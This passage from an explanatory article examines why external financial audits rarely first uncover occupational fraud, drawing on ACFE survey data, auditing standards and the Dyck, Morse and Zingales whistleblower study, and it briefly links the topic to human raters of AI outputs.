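# How rarely external financial audits uncover fraud, and what this implies for people who rate AI outputs

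## What an external audit checks and what it promises about fraud

In an external audit, an outside accounting firm checks an organization's financial statements each year and publishes an opinion on them. These statements record what the organization earned, spent, owns and owes. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, covers 2,402 cases. Among these cases, 83 percent of the victim organizations had external audits, yet external auditors were first to find only about 2 percent of the frauds. The question of how regular checks can miss what is there also applies to raters, who grade or compare AI outputs. Developers use the raters' judgments to train or assess their models.

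### A yearly audit from start to finish

Suppose a listed American company makes pumps and closes its books every December 31. Federal law has required listed companies to publish audited accounts for more than 90 years, according to the *Investor Bulletin* (2025) from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB to oversee these audits, and it writes the rules that the pump company's auditor has to follow. Under *AS 1000*, the PCAOB's general standard, the company's managers are responsible for preparing the accounts and the auditor for the opinion on them.

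Before taking the job, an accounting firm has to decide whether it is competent to do it and independent of the company. It is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt its impartiality. The pump company's audit committee, a group of directors independent of management, chooses the firm and sets its pay. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave audit committees that responsibility, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *2025 Institutional Investor Survey* (2026). The company still pays the fee.

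The audit team then works out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. The PCAOB tells auditors to presume a fraud risk in revenue, so the team asks how someone at the pump company could record sales too early or invent them. Many countries outside the United States use the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its revised standard, *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), applies to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2026. It requires the team to discuss what pressures managers face, how they could falsify the accounts and hide it, and how someone could steal from the company. The team must also review earlier estimates, such as last year's forecast of how many customers would fail to pay, for signs that managers are biased in one direction.

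The auditor first tests the company's controls, which are its safeguards against mistakes and theft. One control might be a rule that the person who approves a payment may not also send it, and the auditor checks a selection of payments to confirm that two people were involved. The auditor also tests the figures directly by tracing a selection of recorded sales to contracts, shipping papers and bank receipts, recalculating sums, and comparing each month's profit margin with what the auditor would expect. Someone from the audit firm watches the inventory count. Where the audit team sees a fraud risk in inventory, the PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the US standard on fraud, suggests arriving unannounced, opening boxes and looking for stacks that are hollow in the middle.

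Most of this evidence comes from the company. Its staff keep the ledger, file the invoices and explain whatever looks odd.

The main exception is confirmations, which are written replies from outsiders, such as the company's bank or a customer, about a balance or transaction. The PCAOB's *AS 2310* treats evidence from a knowledgeable outsider as generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. The auditor picks the items, sends the requests and receives the replies directly, so that nobody at the company can intercept or alter them. For cash held by third parties and money owed by customers, the auditor must either get confirmation or look at the outsider's own records. The standard relaxes this requirement for customer debts if experience shows that confirmation is not feasible.

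The wording of the request also affects the quality of the evidence. If the form states the balance, the customer can easily sign to confirm it without checking. If the customer has to fill in the amount, the evidence may be better, but fewer customers return the form. With some requests, the customer replies only if they disagree. Silence might then mean agreement or an unopened letter, so the PCAOB does not accept these requests as sufficient on their own. When a customer never answers, the auditor follows up and then turns to other evidence, such as later payments and shipping papers. Some of that evidence comes from the company's own files, so the check is then only partly independent of the company.

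Early in the new year, the auditor adds up the misstatements that the company has not corrected and judges whether they matter. If the accounts are fair "in all material respects", the auditor signs an unqualified (clean) opinion, which the company includes in its annual filing. If the auditor cannot get enough evidence, it has to decline to give an opinion or withdraw from the job.

### Theft by employees and false accounts by managers

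Occupational fraud is fraud that people commit against their employer. ACFE divides it into three kinds, which differ greatly in frequency and cost. The examples here are invented.

| Kind | Example at the pump company | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset misappropriation: theft or misuse of the employer's money or property | A purchasing clerk sets up a shell company and bills the employer for consulting that nobody did | 90% | $100,000 |
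| Corruption: misuse of a position for private gain, as in bribery | A buyer takes a kickback from a steel supplier and lets it overcharge | 45% | $150,000 |
| Financial statement fraud: deliberate misstatement or omission in the accounts | The chief executive and finance chief record sales to customers who do not exist | 6% | $1,000,000 |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because 38 percent of the cases combine two or three kinds.

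For an auditor, the important distinction is between fraud by the clerk and fraud by the chief executive. The clerk hides a theft from the employer. If the false invoices total $100,000, the company's reported profit is still about right, because the money really has gone and only the label "consulting" is false. The executives' invented sales make the profit itself false, which deceives the investors and lenders who read the accounts. Unlike the clerk, executives can also bypass controls that bind everyone else, or order subordinates to make entries. Auditors call this management override.

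The PCAOB's fraud standard covers theft only if it leaves the accounts materially wrong. Theft alone, with no corruption or false accounts, makes up 53 percent of ACFE's cases, so a good part of the fraud that auditors failed to find first was probably outside their duty. But this limit doesn't fully explain why auditors so rarely find fraud first. The median loss at organizations with fewer than 100 employees was $126,000, which could well distort a small firm's accounts, and the kind of fraud executives commit is clearly within the auditor's duty at a company of any size.

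### What the auditor promises

Auditors of listed American companies must plan and perform their work to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. The IAASB and the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) set the same goal for fraud. The AICPA writes the rules for audits of private companies, nonprofits, and state and local governments in the United States. It left the goal unchanged when it approved a new fraud standard in August 2026, according to *New Auditing Standard Clarifies and Enhances CPAs’ Responsibilities Relating to Fraud* (2026). How much assurance an audit gives depends on the meaning of "reasonable" and "material".

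A misstatement is material if it is large or important enough to change the decisions of someone relying on the accounts. The PCAOB's *AS 2810 ARM Amendment* cites the US Supreme Court's test: a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen the fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of information. Auditors have to consider small misstatements together as well as singly, and a small one may matter because of what it conceals. If the pump company turns a slight loss into a slight profit by moving one January sale into December, it misleads investors even though the sum is trivial. In *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, accounting staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, say that auditors should not assume even small misstatements are immaterial if someone made them on purpose.

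Reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance, but not certainty. The PCAOB does not define it as a percentage. The auditor gathers evidence until the risk of giving a clean opinion on materially false accounts is "appropriately low", and how low that is is a matter of judgment.

Error and fraud differ in intent. A bookkeeper who enters a sale twice by accident has made an error, and one who does it to reach a profit target has committed fraud. The ledger entry looks the same, but only the second bookkeeper has a reason to forge an order to support it. The PCAOB acknowledges that procedures that work against error may fail against fraud, and that even a properly performed audit may miss a material fraud. It adds that auditors rarely authenticate documents and need not be experts in doing so. According to the IAASB, an auditor is more likely to miss a material misstatement that comes from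 fraud than one that comes from error, and more likely to miss fraud by managers than fraud by employees. The profession's own rules therefore treat the frauds with the largest median losses as among the hardest to catch.

Standard setters counter this by requiring professional skepticism, which means keeping a questioning mind and assessing evidence critically. A skeptical auditor assumes neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest, and does not accept unpersuasive evidence just because the client has behaved well for years. The SEC staff consider even "trust but verify" risky, since an auditor who starts from trust may read the evidence generously. The IAASB requires the auditor to investigate further if something suggests that a document is not authentic. The auditor does not decide whether anyone has broken the law, and managers and the directors who oversee them have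 the main responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud.

So a missed fraud does not by itself show whether an auditor did poor work. But the SEC staff were troubled to hear that auditors often open discussions of fraud by listing what they are not required to do. They argued that this habit could make auditors less skeptical and less likely to detect fraud.

### What the public expects

People have long argued about how far an auditor's duty to detect fraud should reach. In 1896 an English judge, Lord Justice Lopes, called the auditor a watchdog, not a bloodhound. In 1974 Carl Liggio, the general counsel of an accounting firm, gave the disagreement its modern name, the expectation gap. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), an international professional body, traces this history in *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019). It defines the gap as the difference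 between what the public thinks auditors do and what it wants them to do.

ACCA splits the gap into three parts that call for different remedies. People may misunderstand what an audit is (a knowledge gap), auditors may fall short of their own standards (a performance gap), or the standards may require less than the public wants (an evolution gap). A missed fraud could fall under any of the three. ACCA rejects the profession's old habit of blaming the whole gap on public ignorance, pointing out that this neither excuses bad audits nor answers people who want auditors to do more.

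To measure the gap, ACCA surveyed 11,000 people in 11 countries. Only 34 percent picked the right description of an auditor's role from four options. The share ranged from 48 percent in Greece to 25 percent in the UK, which is what random guessing would produce. But one of the wrong options had the auditor "verify" that accounts contain no material mistakes, while the right one had the auditor give an opinion, and a person could miss that distinction while understanding audits fairly well. The survey also found a clearer misunderstanding, with 55 percent agreeing that companies would not fail if auditors did their jobs properly. An audit can flag some signs of trouble, but it does not test whether a company's business model will last.

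The public was more restrained about fraud itself. The Accountant, a trade publication, reported that 34 percent of ACCA's respondents expected auditors always to detect and report any fraud. *Fraud focus in audit reform*, in ACCA's own AB magazine, puts the figure at 35 percent and describes it as what people want rather than what they expect. Either way, about a third of the public holds auditors to a standard that no rulebook sets. Professional investors' views are closer to the rules. The 100 investors polled for the Center for Audit Quality's *Institutional Investor Survey Q1 2025* (2025) gave primary responsibility for fraud to internal audit, the department inside a company that tests its controls and operations, followed closely by managers and boards, and ranked external auditors lower.

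### Detection share and detection rate

How well auditors do against fraud depends on which frauds one counts. The detection share of a party or method is the fraction of discovered frauds that it found first. Its detection rate is the fraction of all frauds, discovered or not, that it finds.

Suppose that 100 frauds are under way at a group of audited companies, and 40 of them come to light. Tips, meaning reports of suspected fraud from employees, customers, vendors or other people, expose 20. Other methods expose 18, and external auditors are first to find 2. The auditors' detection share is 2 out of 40, or 5 percent. Their detection rate is 2 out of 100, or 2 percent. A simple formula connects the figures:

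detection rate = detection share × fraction of all frauds that come to light

In this example, the auditors' detection rate is 5 percent × 40 percent = 2 percent. If the companies open a hotline that exposes another 40 frauds, the auditors' share of exposed frauds falls by half, to 2.5 percent, although their work and their 2 percent rate haven't changed. If instead the only frauds to surface were the auditors' 2 and 2 others, their share would be 50 percent, and their rate would still be 2 percent.

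ACFE's figure of about 2 percent is a detection share, meaning the share of discovered frauds that external auditors found. Including organizations without audits lowers the figure only slightly. If every fraud that external auditors found was at one of the 83 percent of organizations with audits, the share among those organizations is still only about 2.4 percent. Calculating a detection rate would require an estimate of how many frauds stay hidden, which can't be made from ACFE's cases because its members can report only the frauds that somebody found.

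## How fraud inside organizations first comes to light

The cases come from Certified Fraud Examiners, investigators who hold ACFE's professional credential. For the 2026 edition, ACFE ran an online survey from July to September 2025 and asked each examiner to describe the largest occupational fraud they had investigated since January 2024. It received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them, from 143 countries and territories. A case counted only if the investigation was over and the examiner was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud.

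These rules affect which frauds appear in the figures. Among the respondents, 29 percent had investigated more than 20 cases in two years, but each could submit only one. Small thefts that a single examiner handles in large numbers are therefore rarer in the sample than in everyday work. This should raise the share of frauds detected by external auditors, who look for large misstatements.

The survey may undercount fraud found by external auditors because of who responded. Of the examiners, 59 percent investigate fraud in-house for a single employer. By main occupation, 22 percent are internal auditors and only 2 percent are external auditors. An in-house examiner probably sees most of the thefts that colleagues report, but may never see a case that an outside auditor takes straight to the board and its lawyers.

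The sample in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) isn't random, and the association warned that some findings probably reflect which organizations hire fraud examiners. The sample also omits frauds that nobody noticed. The Anti-Fraud Collaboration notes in *The Impact of Fraud at U.S. Public Companies Benchmarking Report* (2025) that organizations do not formally report every fraud they detect, so known losses are an imperfect measure of the total.

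### What exposed the frauds

The survey asked how each fraud first came to light. The answers add up to 100 percent.

| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tip | 43% |
| Internal audit | 15% |
| Management review | 13% |
| Document examination | 5% |
| Account reconciliation | 5% |
| Other | 5% |
| By accident | 4% |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% |
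| External audit | 2% |
| Surveillance or monitoring | 2% |
| Notification by law enforcement | 2% |
| Confession | 1% |

In a management review, managers examine the accounts, transactions or controls in their own area. Account reconciliation means comparing two records of the same money, such as the ledger and the bank statement.

The regional results support the figure for external audit. They range from 0 percent in Asia-Pacific and in Latin America and the Caribbean to 4 percent in sub-Saharan Africa and in the Middle East and North Africa. Their average, weighted by the number of cases in each region, is about 2.2 percent.

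Tips exposed about 20 times as many frauds as external audits did. Employees gave 55 percent of the tips, customers 21 percent and vendors 11 percent, while 14 percent were anonymous. These people often know things an auditor doesn't. For example, a warehouse worker may know that a delivery never arrived, even though the auditor sees a signed receipt for it.

Little of this knowledge reaches external auditors directly. In the 2024 edition of ACFE's report, only 1 percent of whistleblowers who did not use a hotline or similar channel went first to the external auditor, compared with 29 percent who went to their direct supervisor. Even after the fraud was discovered, external auditors were alerted in only 9 percent of the 2026 cases.

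### The share among audited organizations

The external auditors' share of about 2.4 percent among audited organizations rests on few cases:

- audited cases: 83% × 2,402 ≈ 1,990
- cases that external auditors found first: 2% × 2,402 ≈ 48
- share: 48 ÷ 1,990 ≈ 2.4%

This is about one case in 41. Because of rounding, a printed 2 percent could mean anything from 1.5 to 2.5 percent (36 to 60 cases), so the share among audited victims could be anywhere from 1.8 to 3.0 percent (one case in 55 to one in 33).

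The counts are approximate because ACFE drops blank and "don't know" answers before it calculates each percentage. Probably fewer than 2,402 examiners answered the detection question. That would lower the count of 48 but leave the share about the same, if the examiners who skipped the question had cases similar to everyone else's.

### A larger share in earlier editions

Twenty years ago, external audits were the first to uncover a much larger share of frauds, according to ACFE's *2004 Report to the Nation on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* and its *Report to the Nation on Occupational Fraud & Abuse* (2006).

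| Edition | External audit | Tips | Methods per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 11.5% | 43.0% | One or more |
| 2004 | 10.9% | 39.6% | One or more |
| 2006 | 12.0% | 34.2% | One or more |
| 2024 | 3% | 43% | One |
| 2026 | 2% | 43% | One |

Part of the drop comes from a change in how the survey counted cases. In the early editions, examiners could name several detection methods for one case, so the 2006 shares add up to about 115 percent. If they are scaled down to total 100 percent, the share for external audits is 10.5 percent, still five times today's figure.

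The sample changed too, though this explains little of the fall in the share of frauds found by external audits. The 2006 survey covered only the United States, but the 2026 share for the United States and Canada is also 2 percent. Small businesses, where external audits found more of the frauds, made up 36 percent of cases in 2006 and about a quarter in 2026. Adjusting the 2006 share for that shift lowers it by about one percentage point.

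A change in the survey's list of answers may matter more. The early editions showed six detection methods, and the 2026 edition shows twelve. Suppose an auditor asks for a bank reconciliation and a clerk preparing it notices that money is missing. An examiner might have credited the external audit in 2006 but could just as well choose "account reconciliation" in 2026. The external auditors' share has probably fallen, but the survey can't show by how much.

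### Small thefts and million-dollar frauds

One defense of auditors is that most of these frauds are too small to concern them. The median loss in 2026 was $104,000. ACFE noted in 2004 that auditors commonly start from a threshold of 5 percent of annual income when judging whether something is material. For a company that earns $12 million a year, the threshold would be $600,000, and three quarters of the losses in the 2026 sample were no larger than that.

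The frauds that external auditors do find are larger and older than most. A chart in ACFE's 2026 edition gives their median loss as $375,000 and their median duration as 18 months, compared with 12 months for all cases. A statistical table in the same edition gives the median loss as $334,000, from 37 cases. Both losses are more than three times the overall median. They probably differ because they come from different sets of cases. Tips account for only a third of the cases in the table, compared with 43 percent in the main results, so the table seems to leave out many cases detected by tips. In the 2024 edition, the chart and the table both gave $227,000.

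For falsified financial statements, the survey records the size of the misstatement as the loss, even if no money left the company. If external auditors find a larger share of these cases than of other frauds, this would raise the median loss among the frauds they find.

The same data give a rough idea of how auditors do against large frauds. One case in five cost at least $1 million. Of the frauds that external auditors found, at least a quarter but fewer than half were that large. Their share of the million-dollar frauds therefore lies between these limits:

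- lower limit: 2% × 25% ÷ 20% = 2.5%
- upper limit: 2% × 50% ÷ 20% = 5%

Leaving out the smaller cases raises the external auditors' share from 2 percent to at most 5 percent. This is still an imperfect test of materiality, because $1 million is a small amount for a company that earns billions.

External audits exposed 16.4 percent of the 71 cases of at least $1 million in ACFE (2004), compared with 10.9 percent of all cases. In 45 of the 71, the examiner also gave the victim's yearly revenue. The loss exceeded 5 percent of revenue in 26 of those 45 cases, and external audits exposed 6 of the 26, or 23 percent. Five of the 26 victims were listed companies, and external audits exposed none of those five frauds.

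Five percent of revenue is a high threshold, because most companies' profits are only a fraction of their revenue. Audits should be best at finding frauds of that size, yet more than three quarters came to light in some other way. But 26 cases is a small sample, and some of the victims may have had no auditor. A loss that built up over several years may also have been smaller in each year's accounts.

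External auditors did relatively well at detecting fraud by owners and executives. According to ACFE, they helped expose 27.5 percent of these frauds in 2004 and 21.6 percent in 2006. Both times they ranked ahead of internal audit but behind tips, which exposed about twice as many. This fits the purpose of an external audit, since false accounts usually come from managers. It also fits the difficulty internal auditors face when the suspect is their own chief executive.

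### The "last line of defense"

In *Fighting Fraud* (2024), Dennis McGowan and Andi McNeal give the audit profession's reply to these figures. McGowan works for the Center for Audit Quality, which speaks for auditors of US public companies, and McNeal works for ACFE. They call external auditors the last line of defense in many cases, because of the timing and scope of their work. Employees, managers and internal auditors have the first chance to notice a fraud. On this view, external auditors' 3 percent share in the 2024 edition means the system of checks is working, and a much higher share would mean companies had neglected their own safeguards.

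If external audits are the last line of defense against fraud, they should expose a larger share of it where earlier safeguards are weak. ACFE's 2006 figures roughly fit this. External audits helped expose 18 percent of frauds at small businesses, few of which had an internal audit department, but only 4.5 percent at listed companies. However, 36 percent of the frauds at small businesses were discovered by accident, twice the share that external audits helped expose.

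The larger problem is that the share would look the same if the reply were false. Imagine two groups of companies with 1,000 frauds each:

| | Auditors catch most of what reaches them | Auditors miss most of what reaches them |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds that earlier safeguards expose | 950 | 400 |
| Frauds that reach the auditors | 50 | 600 |
| Frauds that the auditors find | 30 | 18 |
| Frauds that surface later by other means | 0 | 182 |
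| Frauds that never surface | 20 | 400 |
| Auditors' detection share | 30 ÷ 980 = 3.1% | 18 ÷ 600 = 3.0% |
| Fraction they find of the frauds that reach them | 60% | 3% |

External auditors detect about 3 percent of the discovered frauds in both groups. In the first group they are excellent at catching frauds that were missed earlier, while in the second they are nearly useless. The two groups would look the same in a survey of discovered frauds, so a 3 percent share can't show that the checks are working.

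The length of the frauds is better evidence. In the 2026 edition, ACFE reports that 35 percent of frauds lasted longer than 18 months. If auditors finish their work within six months of the year-end, each of those frauds outlasted at least one complete audit, because a year-end fell within its first 12 months. If the reply were right, few frauds would outlast an audit, because earlier safeguards would stop most of them and the auditor would catch many of the rest.

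Applying this share to the roughly 1,990 audited victims gives about 700 frauds that went through an audit without being stopped. External auditors were the first to find about 48 frauds of any length. Even if all 48 were among the 700, other people or methods exposed more than 90% of those long-running frauds.

The figure of 700 is probably somewhat high, because frauds at audited organizations were shorter, lasting a median of 12 months, compared with 15 elsewhere. Many of the 700 were too small to be material, and some had only just begun at the first audit. These reasons for missing a fraud are weaker for the 5 percent of frauds that lasted more than five years. Their median loss was about $1.1 million, and each would have continued through at least four audits at an organization audited yearly.

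In the detection table, 7 percent of frauds were exposed by accident, confession or the police, compared with 2 percent by external auditors. Neither the organization's safeguards nor its auditors had caught that 7 percent. Frauds that came to light through the police had run for a median of 24 months.

McGowan and McNeal are right that the low share of frauds uncovered by external audits doesn't alone prove that auditors do poor work. But they also make the stronger claim that the low share shows the system is working, which is hard to reconcile with so many long-running frauds at audited organizations.

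### How external auditors found their cases

The 2024 survey was the first to include a question about which audit procedure had exposed the fraud. McGowan and McNeal report that standard procedures, such as tracing records and testing balances, exposed 58 percent of the cases found by external auditors. Another 33 percent came from fraud inquiries, in which auditors ask managers and others directly about fraud. The survey lists 52 such cases, so if every respondent answered the question, these shares are about 30 and 17 cases.

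A third of the finds therefore began with something a person told the auditor, which makes them a little like tips. These finds don't show whether inquiries work better or worse than tests of records, because nobody counted the audits in which the same questions or tests missed an ongoing fraud.

### Smaller losses at audited organizations

External audits might still be useful if they limit fraud, even when they aren't the first to find it. In the 2026 edition, the median loss was $100,000 at organizations with external audits, 33 percent lower than the $150,000 at those without. The difference was larger in the 2024 data, where audited victims lost 52 percent less and caught frauds twice as fast. McGowan and McNeal take this as a sign that audits are valuable.

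Earlier surveys found the reverse. In 2004, ACFE reported a higher median loss at audited organizations and called it disappointing to find no sign that audits reduced losses. In 2006, ACFE again found higher losses at audited organizations, where frauds also ran for a median of 23 months, compared with 18 months at unaudited ones. An effect of auditing would be unlikely to change direction between surveys, so differences between the organizations in each sample are a more likely explanation.

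Audited organizations differ from unaudited ones in many ways. In 2026, 91 percent of victim organizations with at least 100 employees had external audits, compared with 51 percent of smaller ones, and the larger organizations were also more likely to have each of the other safeguards in the survey. All 18 safeguards that ACFE examined were associated with lower losses. Losses were 50 percent lower at organizations with a code of conduct, a larger difference than for external audits, although a written code can't detect fraud by itself. Much of the apparent benefit of any one safeguard probably comes from the others, or from the kind of organization that adopts them all.

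The 33 percent figure is also rough. The medians for internal audit departments are the same as those for hotlines, $100,000 and $150,000, which suggests that many examiners gave round numbers.

The survey also leaves out any fraud that audits deter. A purchasing clerk who expects the auditor to check supplier invoices may decide not to steal, but ACFE surveys only people who have investigated a fraud, so its data would not include this case.

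## Who exposed frauds at large listed companies

Most of ACFE's cases are thefts from an employer, at organizations of every size. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers only large American listed companies, all of which must have external audits. When a company's own managers and directors did not expose the fraud, auditors did so in about 10 percent of cases, less often than employees, journalists or industry regulators. An October 2009 draft (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) describes the data in detail.

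### From 2,171 lawsuits to 216 alleged frauds

When bad news lowers a company's share price, American law firms routinely file a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of all the shareholders who lost money. A serious fraud that becomes public is therefore likely to lead to one. Dyck and colleagues started from a Stanford University database of these suits. They worried mainly that many of the suits had no merit, so they removed cases in several steps.

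| Step | Cases left |
|---|---|
| All suits in the database, 1996 to 2004 | 2,171 |
| Keep only US companies with at least $750 million in assets | 501 |
| Drop suits that ended in dismissal or settled for less than $3 million, and suits about separate kinds of misconduct, such as abuses in mutual fund trading | 230 |
| Drop suits over bad results that managers could not have foreseen | 216 |

The $3 million cutoff came from earlier research on which suits have merit. The sample also includes some suits that the shareholders' lawyers dropped because the company went bankrupt, since there may have been a real fraud but no money left to recover.

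The 216 cases are only alleged frauds. Companies settle before a verdict because their directors' insurance does not pay if a court finds fraud, and they almost never admit wrongdoing. Some cases may have been gross negligence or honest mistakes. This uncertainty matters less for judging auditors, because their duty covers errors as well as fraud.

### Identifying who came first

For each case, the researchers searched a news archive from three months before the alleged fraud began until the settlement. They read about 800 articles per case to find who started the chain of events that brought the fraud to light. This was often not the person the press called the whistleblower. At Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, the press gave that label to an employee, Sherron Watkins, but the researchers credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, which had raised questions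 earlier.

A law student and at least one author coded each case independently, and all three authors discussed the unclear ones. A year later they coded every case again without looking at their first answers. They also circulated 70 pages of supporting news extracts to other researchers and asked for corrections.

Short sellers, investors who bet that a share price will fall, profit when a fraud becomes public but have good reasons to hide their part in exposing it. The authors therefore credited short sellers whenever bets against a company had risen far above their usual level in the three months before exposure, even if someone else had appeared to come first. This moved 17 cases to short sellers, so most of their 22 cases rest on trading patterns rather than direct evidence.

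In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's managers or directors disclosed the problem themselves. The other 152 divide as follows:

| Who first exposed the fraud | Cases | Share | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
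| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| External auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

The last column gives more weight to cases with larger settlements and fines, up to a cap. Without the cap, two cases, Enron and the travel and services company Cendant, would have dominated the results.

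The auditors' share of 10.5 percent is about five times the 2 percent in ACFE's 2026 survey, partly because it leaves out the 64 cases that companies disclosed themselves, while ACFE includes frauds that managers and internal auditors found. With those 64 cases included, auditors account for 16 of 216 cases, or 7.4 percent. The rest of the difference probably comes from the kind of fraud, since misleading accounts at a large company are closer to what auditors look for than a clerk's false invoices.

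The auditors' share is also uncertain because it rests on only 16 cases. If the 152 cases were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 7 and 16 percent. Auditors clearly exposed only a small minority of these frauds, but the data can't establish that they did worse than journalists, who exposed 20. Doubtful coding doesn't seem to have distorted the result, since the auditors' share was 11.6 percent among the 112 cases with the clearest evidence about who exposed the fraud first.

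Many web pages put the auditors' share at 14 percent instead. That figure comes from an early draft, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), whose abstract is still on the website of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organization. The draft also had higher shares for employees (19 percent) and industry regulators (16 percent). The later version credits more cases to short sellers, but this explains only part of the drop in the auditors' share, which would still be only 11.3 percent without that step. Other changes to the sample or the coding must explain the rest.

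### Were these frauds within the auditors' reach?

The defense that most frauds are too small to concern an auditor is much weaker here. The median case led to $34 million in settlements and fines, and the mean was $198 million. Share prices fell by an average of 20 percent in the two days around the exposure. A few collapses may have inflated that average, but a calculation based on medians still shows a fall of up to about 6 percent. Part of the fall may reflect fear of fines and lawsuits. Even so, a sudden drop suggests that investors learned something material. Giving larger cases more weight also lowered the share of frauds that auditors exposed, whereas one would expect it to raise that share if small cases were dragging down their record.

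Another reason some of the frauds may have been outside an auditor's duty is that they did not make the accounts false. At Northeast Utilities, a power company in the sample, an engineer raised concerns about safety. In 84 of the 216 cases, the company did not restate its accounts, plan to restate them, take a special accounting charge or face an accounting investigation.

The published counts do not show how many of the 132 accounting cases outsiders exposed, but they do set an upper limit on the auditors' share. If all 16 of the auditors' cases and all 64 of the cases that companies disclosed themselves concerned accounting, then outsiders exposed 132 − 64 = 68 accounting cases, and auditors exposed 16 of those, or 24 percent. Other outsiders therefore exposed at least three quarters of the accounting cases that companies did not disclose themselves.

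A harder problem is that any count of this kind misses frauds that never become public. Suppose an auditor finds invented sales and makes the company remove them before it publishes its accounts. Investors never see false figures, the share price doesn't fall and nobody sues. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaves out frauds caught this early, as well as those never caught. If auditors stop many frauds before publication, the share of public scandals they expose understates their value, and no list of scandals can show by how much.

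Auditors may also have privately pressed managers to disclose frauds already in the accounts. The authors credited an outsider whenever news coverage showed that a threat of exposure had forced the company to confess, but some pressure may have gone unreported. If auditors had prompted all 64 of the companies' own disclosures, they would have exposed 80 of the 216 frauds, or 37 percent. The real figure is probably far lower, because most of those disclosures came with a change of managers or a financial crisis.

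### Knowledge from ordinary work, and reasons to use it

Dyck and colleagues explain the pattern by what each group knows and what it gains from reporting fraud. Employees, industry regulators and analysts learn a lot about a company by doing their jobs, so finding fraud takes them little or no extra effort. An engineer trying to meet a safety standard may run into managers who are hiding a problem. A regulator inspecting a drug maker's products may come across records that contradict what the company told investors. But a short seller or a lawyer has to search public reports without knowing whether there is anything to find.

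To measure these effects, the authors treated each of the 152 cases as a choice among the ten groups in the table. They then estimated which features made a group more likely to be the one that exposed the fraud:

- A direct financial gain from exposure raised the probability by 23 percentage points.
- A possible career benefit raised it by 11.5 points.
- Having to rely on information from outside the company lowered it by 15 points.

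When the authors weighted the cases by size, lack of inside information no longer made a clear difference to who exposed the fraud. They suggest that the effort of investigating deters people in ordinary cases but not when the stakes are very high.

These estimates describe the 152 cases better than they test the explanation, because the authors decided which groups had inside information by checking where the people in these same cases had obtained it. Only employees and auditors qualified. Auditors had access and a legal duty to look at the accounts, yet they exposed fewer frauds than employees, who usually had no such duty. Access alone is therefore not enough, and auditors' access may also be less useful than employees' access, since auditors work mostly from the company's own records.

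### Rewards in healthcare

Healthcare offers a better test of whether money motivates people to expose fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the federal government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Hospitals and other healthcare companies get much of their income from the government, so their employees have a realistic chance of a reward. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds (41 percent) but only 19 of the 135 frauds in other industries (14 percent). According to the paper's statistical test, a gap this wide would arise by chance in about 1 in 200 samples.

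The researchers checked several other explanations. They found no sign that employees speak up more in closely regulated industries in general. Healthcare companies might also have fewer layers of management, which would let more employees see what executives do. Employees did expose more frauds in industries with fewer layers, but the difference between healthcare and other industries remained.

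The paper also examines whether rewards encourage baseless accusations. By its counts, 13 of 30 healthcare suits (43 percent) failed its filters, compared with 58 percent in other industries. (The draft prints 37 percent for healthcare, which does not match these counts.) The lower healthcare rate is only partly reassuring because these are shareholder suits. Employees could file many false reward claims without changing that rate.

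The healthcare result also depends on very few people. The paper's list of employee whistleblowers includes four cases with reward suits, all at healthcare companies, and one executive, Donald McLendon, brought two of them. The other three healthcare employees in the sample have no reward suit on record. The data do show a gap between healthcare and other industries, but rewards may explain only part of it.

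Dyck and colleagues nevertheless recommended extending rewards to corporate fraud in general, a step that Congress took for violations of securities law in 2010.

### What speaking up cost employees

Employees usually had little to gain from exposing fraud unless they received a reward. In 82 percent of the cases where the whistleblower's name became public, the employee lost their job, quit under pressure or had to accept very different duties. Some could not find other work in their industry, and some left town to escape harassment. In 10 of the 26 employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous.

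The largest reward in the sample, $70 million, went to Jim Alderson, who exposed fraud at the hospital company Quorum. He lost his job and lived in five towns over the next ten years. George Galatis, the engineer at Northeast Utilities, appeared on the cover of *Time* magazine and later said he would not blow the whistle again.

Known whistleblowers are people who decided that speaking up was worth it. Employees who kept quiet probably expected to fare worse, so the known cases likely understate how badly the average employee would fare after speaking up.

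Some employees who exposed fraud had reasons other than money. In about a third of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower may have wanted to avoid legal liability for taking part in the fraud. Others were disputing their dismissal, and the authors could not tell whether the company had fired them for complaining internally or they had spoken out in revenge.

Journalists who exposed a fraud fared better than colleagues in similar jobs. Within a year, 18 percent of the 17 reporters who had exposed one had moved to a better job and none to a worse one. Among 154 colleagues, 10 percent moved up and 12 percent moved down. Journalists gain more when the company is famous, which fits the finding that the media exposed a much larger share of the biggest frauds than of frauds overall.

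### What it cost auditors

An auditor who exposes a client's fraud risks losing the client. The authors counted how often companies changed auditors in the year the fraud came to light or in the following three months.

| Companies | Number | Changed auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor exposed the fraud | 16 | 50% |
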